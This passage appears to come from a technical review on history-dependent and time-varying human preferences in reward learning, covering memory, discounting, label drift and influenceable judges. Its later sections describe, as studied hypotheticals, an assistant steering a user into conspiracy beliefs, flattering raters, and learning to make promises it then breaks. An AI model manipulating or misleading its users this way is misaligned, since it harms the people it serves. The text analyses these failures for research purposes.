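If nothing came before, the first ending is better. After an earlier pain of 9, neither ending raises the peak, so only the last moment matters and the second ending is better. Because the ranking depends on what came before, these preferences violate memorylessness if the state records only the present pain.

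Adding the worst pain so far to the state fixes this. Once the doctor knows that number, nothing else about the past affects which ending is better. If patients rate pain on an 11-point scale, a procedure with 20 moments has more than 600 billion billion possible histories, but the worst pain so far has only 11 possible values.

With the repair, the doctor can work backwards to find the plan with the lowest score, even if that plan prolongs the pain. For example, after a pain of 9, adding one more moment at 4 lowers the score from 9 to 6.5.

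### Which pasts can share a state

For other preferences, it is harder to tell what an agent has to remember. Pitis's rule merges histories that end in the same place if the ranking of all continuations is the same after each. He cites a working example from 2015, a game-playing agent whose neural network carries information from each step to the next. He also suggests that a designer could treat memorylessness as a limit on the agent, since many agents cannot see the past anyway. But that limit does not make the preferences of the people the agent serves memoryless.

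Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the memory from axioms. He considers a person who ranks life paths, each made up of a history so far and a plan for the rest. This person can compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. There are six axioms:

- Order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: a slight change to a history or a plan does not reverse a strict preference.
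- Dynamic consistency: take two plans with the same consumption today. If one will be at least as good as the other whatever happens next, it is at least as good today.
- Terminal compatibility: in the last period, the ranking follows a given value for each complete history.
- Compensated monotonicity: consuming more today is better, provided the person is equally well off from tomorrow onwards, whatever happens.
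- Weak separability: today's consumption does not affect how the person ranks gambles over how well off they will be tomorrow.

Haskell also assumes that every such gamble has a sure value between its worst and best results, and that some plan is certain to deliver that value. Completeness is a stronger assumption here than usual, because the person must compare plans across mutually exclusive pasts.

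Two histories can then share a state if they meet three conditions:

1. The present situation is the same.
2. Every plan is exactly as good after one history as after the other.
3. After the same consumption and the same next event, the two histories still meet these conditions.

An example shows why the third condition is necessary. Suppose one history makes today's meal better by 1 and another makes tomorrow's meal better by 1. If the person adds up the value of their meals, any given plan is worth the same today after either history. By tomorrow, the person will have had the benefit under the first history but not under the second, so the two histories need separate states.

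Haskell proves that this merging gives the smallest memory from which we can calculate the person's valuations step by step. Any other memory that works contains at least the same information.

His second condition is stricter than Pitis's rule, which requires only the same order. Suppose an anaesthetic keeps all later pain at 8 or below. Two patients whose worst pain so far was 9 and 10 then rank all endings the same way, by the last moment alone. Pitis's rule merges them and subtracts an extra half point for the step that raised the peak to 10. Haskell's rule keeps them apart because the second patient gets a worse score from every ending.

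Habits are one of Haskell's main examples. A person compares this year's consumption with a habit stock, which is a weighted average of last year's stock and consumption. If both weights are one half and the stock starts at 30, consuming 20 and then 40 gives a stock of 32.5, and so does consuming 40 and then 30. The two histories can share a state, although total consumption was 60 in one and 70 in the other.

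### The Bellman equation with a memory

Let x be the present situation together with the memory, and x′ the next situation with the updated memory. The best value available in period t satisfies

J_t(x) = max over c of W_t( x, c, M_t( x, J_{t+1}(x′) ) )

where c is consumption, W the aggregator and M the certainty equivalent. This is the equation of Kreps and Porteus, except that the person's attitudes to time and risk may now depend on the past through x.

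The peak-and-end score violates compensated monotonicity because comfort affects it only through the worst or last moment. The equation still works for that score. Haskell proves that the equation works for any memory that reproduces the person's valuations and that we can update from one step to the next, even one that a designer guessed.

The result covers only problems with a fixed last period, finitely many situations and bounded consumption. Its continuity assumption excludes an agent who resents any spending above an agreed limit, however small the excess. The agent's options must also depend only on the situation and the memory, and must change smoothly with them. The agent therefore has to remember its bank balance if an empty account restricts what it can do, even if the balance doesn't affect its preferences.

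Even the smallest memory may have to take many possible values. The stock of the person with the habit is a single number, but if they always consume either 0 or 1, no two histories of the same length give the same stock. After 20 periods there are more than a million possible stocks, one for each history.

### Reward models that read the past

A developer who doesn't know what judges remember can train the reward model to learn this from their labels. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduced reward models with a small memory, updated at every step. Part of the motivation was people's tendency to judge an experience by its peak and end. In four of the paper's five tasks, an agent moves around a map towards a treasure and sees only its own position.

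| Task | How the reward depends on the past |
|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step after that |
| Moving | The treasure moves left and right as time passes |
| Key | The treasure pays only if the agent has already visited another zone |
| Charger | The treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone |

In the fifth task, a spacecraft must stay on its landing pad for 50 steps, then take off again and hover.

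A program rated whole trajectories in place of a person. In the key task, the mean squared error in the predicted total was 7.76 for a model without memory and between 0.36 and 0.49 for three models with memory.

The agents also needed the memory. Agents given the true reward without the hidden information behind it did poorly. Agents that could see the best reward model's memory did much better, and in the timer and spacecraft tasks they beat agents given the true hidden information. The memory's design also mattered. All three reward models with a memory taught agents to land the spacecraft, but only one reliably taught them to hover afterwards.

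Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human judgements, which they made themselves by comparing pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots, between 100 and 1,000 pairs for each dataset. In their model, the reward at each step depends on everything in the clip up to that point. Each step also has a weight that depends on the whole clip, so a decisive moment can count for more. The researchers tested this model against a memoryless one and against a design from Early and colleagues that has a memory but weights all steps equally.

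| Tasks | Task's own reward | No memory | Memory, equal weights | Memory and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | **49.4** |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | **83.7** |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | **74.7** |

The scores are success rates for the arm and percentages of an expert's performance for the other tasks. Memory alone improved the maze score only a little and slightly lowered the arm's success rate, so much of the gain may come from the weights or from the network's design.

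A gain from memory also does not prove that people's judgements are history-dependent. The researchers repeated the tests with a program that judged clips by the sum of the task's own rewards, a memoryless criterion. In the maze, the full model still beat the memoryless one by 50 to 26. The hopping and walking tasks provide better evidence. With the program as judge, the two models scored almost the same (80.1 and 79.6), but with human judges the gap was 21 points. However, most of that gap comes from one of the four datasets, on which the memoryless model's results varied widely between runs.

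The clearest case is a one-legged robot that learned to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons. It failed with a memoryless reward model because the reward has to depend on how many turns the robot has already made.

In the main experiments, the reward depended on up to 100 past steps, but the policy and value function received only the current state as input. Giving them a memory should help in theory, but adding the previous step's predicted reward to their input lowered the maze score from 49 to 38. Kim and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which suited memoryless agents, caused the drop. The added reward is also a single number, which may be too little memory to help.

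### What the agent cannot see in the judge

A recording does not show everything that shapes a judgement. A reader who grows frustrated with a text, for example, may mark its later paragraphs more harshly. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) study how an agent can learn from feedback that depends on such an internal state. The agent never observes the state, but it needs only the average reward for each visible history to choose well.

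Treating every history as a separate state is correct, but the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Kausik and colleagues avoid this growth when learning how one situation leads to the next, although learning the reward can still take a lot of data. Feedback during the task can help a lot. In one of their examples, a combination lock clicks at each digit only if every digit so far is right. With six digits and ten options for each, finding the combination can take a million attempts without clicks, but at most 60 if the clicks are reliable and each digit's options are tried in turn.

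The hidden facts may also concern the world or the user's intentions. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that two histories can then produce the same observation but different expected rewards, so no memoryless reward model can fit both. Their method uses the history to estimate how likely each hidden situation is, and the reward model scores those estimates. More comparisons reduce one part of the error in the learned reward, but they don't remove the part that comes from the system's inexact model of how hidden situations change.

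Their guarantee requires old mistakes to fade. Let κ_P measure how much the possible next situations overlap for any two hidden situations, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Let κ_Φ measure the same for what the system observes. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

If κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.5, and the expected error in the estimates is never more than twice the limit on the error that each step adds. But a broken promise can't be undone, so a user to whom the agent has broken a promise can never end up in the same situation as one to whom it hasn't. This makes κ_P 0, so the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system may still be able to learn such facts, though the guarantee doesn't cover them.

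Memoryless reward models remain in use. Nayak and colleagues score each step of their off-road robot's routes separately, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also starts from a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Both collect judges' reasons as well as their choices. A judge might cite an earlier event, but a reward based only on the current step can reflect that event only if the state records it.

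### Errors that depend on the past

The theory predicts how history dependence would affect a preference-trained system. Suppose judges watch whole procedures and choose between the two endings by applying the usual logistic formula to peak-and-end scores. In half the procedures the ending follows a pain of 9, and in the other half nothing comes before it. A developer then fits a reward model that takes only the endings as input.

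| Before the ending | Judges who choose "5, then 4" | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.2% | 44.6% |
| a pain of 9 | 26.9% | 44.6% |

The prediction is about 18 percentage points too low for one past and 18 too high for the other. These errors cancel on average, so the developer will notice them only by sorting the errors according to what came before. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. The learned ranking also depends on how often each past appears in the data. The reward model ranks "8, then 2" above "5, then 4", but it would reverse that order if more than about 65% of the endings had nothing before them.

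Value estimates go wrong in the same way whenever different histories lead to the same state. Suppose an assistant is about to send an email for a user. In 10% of conversations, it had promised to ask before sending anything. Users rate the result out of 10.

| | Send at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No promise (90% of conversations) | **8** | 6 |
| Promise to ask (10%) | 0 | **9** |
| Average | **7.2** | 6.3 |

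An assistant whose state leaves out the promise always sends at once, and it values this moment at 7.2 whether or not it made a promise earlier. If training uses that value in place of the actual result, making a promise appears to do no harm, although it leads to a rating of 0. If users also like hearing promises, the assistant will learn to make more of them. Once more than about 18% of conversations contain a promise, asking first has the higher average, and the assistant will ask every time, even where it promised nothing. Crediting each step with the final rating would show that making a promise lowers the rating, but the assistant still couldn't tell when it had a promise to keep.

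Judgements also depend on repetition and earlier harm. If people rate a joke 7 the first time and 2 the fifth, a memoryless reward model gives it one score in between, and the assistant keeps telling it. The model also scores later replies without taking an earlier insult into account, so an assistant that has insulted a user continues without acknowledging it.

The outcome also depends on which parts of the system can see the past:

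| Reward model sees the past | Policy sees the past | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | The policy serves an average of the judges' preferences |
| no | yes | The policy could keep the promise, but its reward gives it no reason to |
| yes | no | The same action earns different rewards for no visible reason, and the policy maximises the average |
| yes | yes | The policy can act on each past correctly |

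Researchers have observed some of these failures. Early and colleagues found that memoryless reward models made large errors and that agents without the hidden information performed poorly, but the judges were simulated. The failed double backflip resulted from real judgements. The examples of promises, jokes and insults are predictions with invented numbers. A language model that reads its full transcript has the memory it needs to avoid these failures, so they are most likely where software shortens the transcript or judges rate single turns out of context.

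### Swapping the beginnings

A developer can test judges for history dependence by taking two trajectories that pass through the same state, as the system defines it, and cutting both at that point. This gives two beginnings, A and B, and two endings, C and D. One group of judges compares "A, then C" with "A, then D", and another compares "B, then C" with "B, then D". If the judges' preferences are memoryless, both groups prefer the same ending.

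When judges choose between the two endings of the medical procedure, 62% would choose "5, then 4" after a painless beginning and 27% would choose it after a pain of 9. About 30 answers for each beginning would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting a smaller one would take many more.

If 90% prefer C after one beginning and 60% after the other, the majority's ranking is the same, so the change in percentages is not enough to show a violation of memorylessness. An earlier step may have a low discount factor, which reduces the differences between everything that follows. The change does contradict the standard formula for fitting rewards, in which a shared beginning cancels out and leaves the percentages unchanged. A strict test would also include gambles over endings, since a violation like the cautious job seeker's appears only in choices between gambles.

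In a simulator, the developer can restart from the shared state and play out either ending. This is harder with conversations because an ending often refers back to its own beginning. A reply that mentions something the user never said will look bad for that reason alone.

If the ranking does change, the developer can use the same test to look for a sufficient memory by choosing a candidate, such as the worst pain so far, and swapping only beginnings that agree on it. A beginning of 9 and then 1 has the same peak as one of 2 and then 9, so if only the peak matters, judges should rank the endings the same way after both. If they don't, the memory leaves out something that affects the ranking. Early and colleagues similarly used hand-made trajectories to check whether the memory in their reward models tracked how long the agent had charged. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues swapped beginnings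 for human judges.

Observing a preference reversal doesn't show what caused it. Haskell gives the example of a person whose anxiety rises after a disaster. The anxiety makes life less pleasant and also makes another disaster seem more likely, and the person's choices may not show which effect is responsible. Similarly, a judge who has just seen a robot drop a cup may prefer that it move slowly from then on, either because the judge expects another accident or because the judge thinks a robot that has broken something ought to be careful. Telling judges how often the robot drops things would help to separate these reasons. If the reversal then disappears, the accident mattered as evidence about the robot, and the developer can add the robot's reliability to the state. If it persists, the judges care about the accident itself, and the agent has to remember it.

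## When judgements change with delay, date or judge, 2019–2026

Judges' rankings can change even when the past is the same. Researchers use the word "non-stationarity" for several causes of this, which have overlapping symptoms but different remedies. A judge may discount short delays more steeply than long ones, or a developer may pool judges who discount at different rates. Both violate stationarity. Judges may also change their minds from one date to another, sometimes because the system influenced them. This violates time invariance.

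### One judge who discounts unevenly

With a fixed discount factor γ, a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. Under hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists think describes people better, its weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some positive number k. If k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The ratio between neighbouring weights keeps changing, so no single γ links the value of one state to the value of the next, and the ordinary Bellman equation does not apply.

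*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds hyperbolic values from exponentially discounted ones. The average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t). For any fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is therefore the average of the values under each γ, and each of those values satisfies its own Bellman equation. The agent learns the values for a limited number of γs and takes a weighted sum. Different weights give other discount curves.

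A hyperbolic agent had to choose between paths, where path number i takes i² steps and pays i. Each attempt carried an unknown risk of ending early. When the risks followed the distribution that makes hyperbolic weights correct, the agent's squared error in valuing the paths was 0.002, against at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor γ. When the risks followed a different distribution, its advantage over the best single γ almost disappeared (0.235 against 0.266). On 19 Atari games, the hyperbolic agent beat the standard agent it was built on in 14. However, an agent that learned the same set of values but acted on only one γ did about as well, so the gain came from learning the extra values and not from hyperbolic choices.

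Neither test shows whether the agent keeps to its plans, and the path task contains only one decision. Suppose k = 1 and an agent can receive 10 in three steps or 15 in four steps.

| How the agent counts delay | Three steps earlier: 10 against 15 | When the 10 is available: 10 against 15 |
|---|---|---|
| From the present moment | 2.5 against **3** | **10** against 7.5 |
| From a fixed starting date | 2.5 against **3** | 2.5 against **3** |

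An agent that measures delay from the current step plans to wait for the reward of 15 but later takes the reward of 10. Unknown risk does not justify this switch, because an agent that has survived three steps has evidence that the risk is low. If it updates its beliefs, one more step has a weight of 4/5 instead of 1/2, so the 15 is worth 12 and the agent still waits.

Learning values for many discount factors at once causes another difficulty, because the averaging rule holds only for a fixed policy. If each value is calculated for the policy that is best under its own γ, the values with a low γ are based on taking the 10 and those with a high γ on waiting. Three steps earlier, their average is about 3.1, although no plan is worth more than 3.

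### Plans that an agent puts off for ever

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) allowed an agent's discount weights to change with its age. They showed that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, at each age, its weights on the remaining dates are proportional to the weights it started with. This condition always holds if delay is measured from a fixed date, but if delay is always measured from the present, it holds only with a constant discount factor, as Strotz had shown.

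Their worst case is an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can take a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. The next prize is always larger, so the agent waits for ever and gets nothing. An agent with a constant γ = 0.9 would take the prize of 3/4 at the third step. They also prove that if the weights change only slightly as the agent ages, it loses little by the standards of its first ranking, so rounding errors in a discount factor are not a concern.

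*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which an agent endlessly put off pursuing a larger reward. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step or earn 1,000 by going without reward for six steps. At one of eleven hyperbolic discounting settings, it planned at each of 200 steps to take the small reward now and start towards the large one at the next step. It scored 792, while an agent that went straight for the large reward scored 33,000. Agents with a constant discount factor always kept to the previous step's plan.

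This evidence is weaker than it looks because the agent learned nothing. It already knew its environment and chose by searching ahead. The published formula, at that setting, also favours starting out at once, by about 100 to 89, so the approximate search or some detail of the program must have contributed to the result.

### Pooling patient and impatient judges

When a developer averages the values of two judges with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the pooled ranking can reverse with delay even though each judge's factor is constant.

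| Option | Judge with 0.9 | Judge with 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| 13 after one step | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 after two steps | 8.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 13 after three steps | 9.48 | 1.63 | **5.55** |

The impatient judge decides the first pair. When both options are two steps further away, that judge cares little about either, so the patient judge decides. If the developer recomputes the average at every step, the agent plans to wait for the 13 but then takes the 10. A large pool of judges can match a single hyperbolic judge exactly. If the pool's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t).

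The same thing can happen inside one agent with two goals. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day's work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these values:

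| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play today, then work for ever | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play for ever | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The agent faces the same table tomorrow, so it plays again and plans to start the day after. It ends up following the worst of the four plans.

### Why a consistent pool needs a memory

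Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids the problem. He asks that the pooled ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that it be indifferent whenever every judge is, and that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow match tomorrow's own ranking. He also asks that every judge have some influence and that the method work for any set of judges. With two judges, the core of the argument is short:

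1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the pooled value must be w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.
2. Take two continuations, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value that the two judges see between them. Putting the same step in front of both continuations changes these differences to γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂.
3. The pooled ranking must have a discount factor γ of its own, so w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).
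4. If the first judge is indifferent between the continuations and the second is not, then D₁ = 0 and γ = γ₂. If only the second is indifferent, γ = γ₁. The equation can hold in both cases only if the judges have the same discount factor.

Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. In the example, both goals start with a weight of 1, and after a day of play the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for another day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The rewards now depend on the past, but the state needs only one extra number per goal.

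Under this repair, the first day's ranking determines all later choices. The repair also favours the more patient judge. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, that judge has more than 350 times the other's weight after ten steps. Pitis doubts that a present generation should bind later ones in this way, and suggests letting the inherited weights fade. At each step, the agent would add η times the inherited weights to 1 − η times a new set.

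He illustrates this with a procrastinator whose tastes shift over ten days towards playing only occasionally. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. With η = 0, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.64. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.11, so it keeps most of the first plan's value while still taking later tastes into account.

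### Labels that go out of date

Developers often collect comparisons over months or years, during which opinions and facts change. Ordinary training treats every label as equally current. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO) to give older comparisons less weight. Each comparison counts 0.95 times as much as one from the following time step, so its weight halves about every 14 steps. (This factor applies to the age of the data, not to future rewards.)

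If judges change their minds at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons reflect their current views. Under a weighting that favours recent comparisons, that 20% gets about 65% of the total weight. Ordinary DPO trains the model mostly on old labels, so the model learns the old preferences.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data with artificial preference drift and tested it on labels from the latest date. In some datasets, the labels came from one reward model up to a change point and from another after it. When the change came late and flipped most of the labels, the new method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the standard ones at predicting current preferences. In other datasets, the answers moved gradually from survey responses in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the new method was right more than 60% of the time,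 compared with about 55% for the standard methods. Without drift, the new method and DPO did equally well.

These experiments show that a trained language model can fit old labels and fail on new ones, but not how fast real judges' opinions change, because the dates were assigned for the experiments. The right weight for old labels depends on that speed, since discarding them wastes data if opinions barely change.

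### A system that changes its judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges whose preferences depend on what the system does. In its main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores it 100 each time. His running total is −100, 0, 100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step on.

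What the assistant should do depends on which Bob counts as the judge:

| Whose judgement counts | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him if the task lasts more than two steps |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him even if the task lasts one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but keep him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | Do nothing |

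Adding Bob's state of mind to the agent's state lets the agent predict his scores, but it doesn't determine which score the agent should maximise. This problem didn't arise for the doctor who had to remember the patient's worst pain so far, because everyone agreed on how to score the finished procedure.

Relying on the initial judge does not prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he is unhappy at every step.

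Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some incentives and creates others. An assistant that looks one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob if it goes by his judgement at each moment. But it may choose clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead would avoid because users lose trust in it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be useful.

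They liken standard training on human comparisons to using the final judgement, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then gain by flattering or persuading the reader. They support the general argument with proofs and small examples, not trained systems.

### Telling the causes apart

Uneven discounting or pooling should be detectable by fitting a discount factor to comparisons, because the fitted factor will change with the delay. For each delay, the table gives the constant factor per step that would produce the same weight.

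| Delay | One judge with 0.9 | Equal pool of 0.9 and 0.5 | Hyperbolic judge, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The difference matters when developers fit rewards to short clips and then train agents on long tasks. If a developer estimates a discount factor of 0.79 per step from the hyperbolic judge's choices on ten-step clips, the agent gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of less than a billionth, while the judge gives it about 1%.

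The developer must fit the discount factor to the judges' answers, not tune it to improve the agent's score. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) scored agents by their undiscounted total reward in a grid with 40 items to collect. The best discount factor for training was about 0.94 when the items were close together and 0.97 when they were spread out, although the goal was the same. A tuned factor can therefore reflect the layout of the task rather than a judge's patience.

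A cleaner design is to ask each judge Halevy's three questions, with outcomes of the agent's task in place of payments. The time between the two outcomes then stays fixed, so the developer can't mistake the effect of a longer interval for the effect of a later start.

| Cause | Sign in a trained system | Test | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge discounts unevenly | Fitted discount factor changes with clip length | Delay both options equally for the same judge on the same day | Human choices often reverse; the effect on fitted rewards is a prediction |
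| The agent restarts the clock | It puts tasks off at every step | Compare each action with the one planned a step earlier | A proof, and one simulated planner |
| The developer pools different judges | The pooled ranking reverses with delay | Check whether any single judge's ranking reverses | A proof and worked examples |
| Judges drift | It fits old labels and fails on new ones | Keep the latest labels for testing | Language models trained on artificial drift |
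| The system influences judges | Judges come to favour what it already does | Assign people at random to use it or not, then have both groups judge the same outputs | Proofs and small examples |

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Testing for influence therefore requires more than a before-and-after comparison, because people also change their minds for other reasons.

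### Whether to keep the first plan

An agent can commit to its first plan by adding the time elapsed to its state. If d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps after the start, then

V_t(s) = max over a of [ d(t) · r(s, a) + E V_{t+1}(s′) ].

Working backwards then finds the plan that the starting ranking puts first, even with hyperbolic weights. According to *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026), most reinforcement learning methods for hyperbolic discounting are designed to find this kind of policy. The approach works only if the clock isn't reset partway through. An assistant that resets it to zero at the start of every conversation can put off a task that spans several conversations, like the procrastinator.

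Replanning at every step lets the agent respond to new judgements, but it can lead to endless delay. The agent can instead treat its later decisions as those of other players and look for an equilibrium, a policy it never gains by departing from for one step. This extends Strotz's consistent planning to problems without an end, but it doesn't help the procrastinator. If future choices don't depend on what the agent does today, playing today always adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3, so playing for ever is the only equilibrium.

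Equilibria can also be hard to find. Cao and Wang note that one may not exist unless the policy can choose at random. They prove that a standard method, which repeatedly improves a slightly randomised policy, converges quickly if discounting is strong enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the method can alternate between two policies for ever, although only one equilibrium exists. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning such equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

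Adding time to the state helps less with preference drift. Son and colleagues also tried writing the date into each prompt, and it made no meaningful difference to ordinary DPO. Even if a model learned how views changed, someone would still have to decide which date's views it should serve. Choosing a fixed reference judge settles that question and gives training a stable target, but it leaves out any good reasons people later find for changing their minds.

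The right response depends on why the judgement changed. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If she is just giving too much weight to the present, the assistant should keep to her first instruction. If her health has recovered and she has reconsidered, it should follow the new one. If the assistant has spent months soothing her worries because that raised her ratings, her new request is a poor guide to what it should do. She makes the same two requests in all three cases, so the assistant cannot tell from comparisons alone which case it faces.
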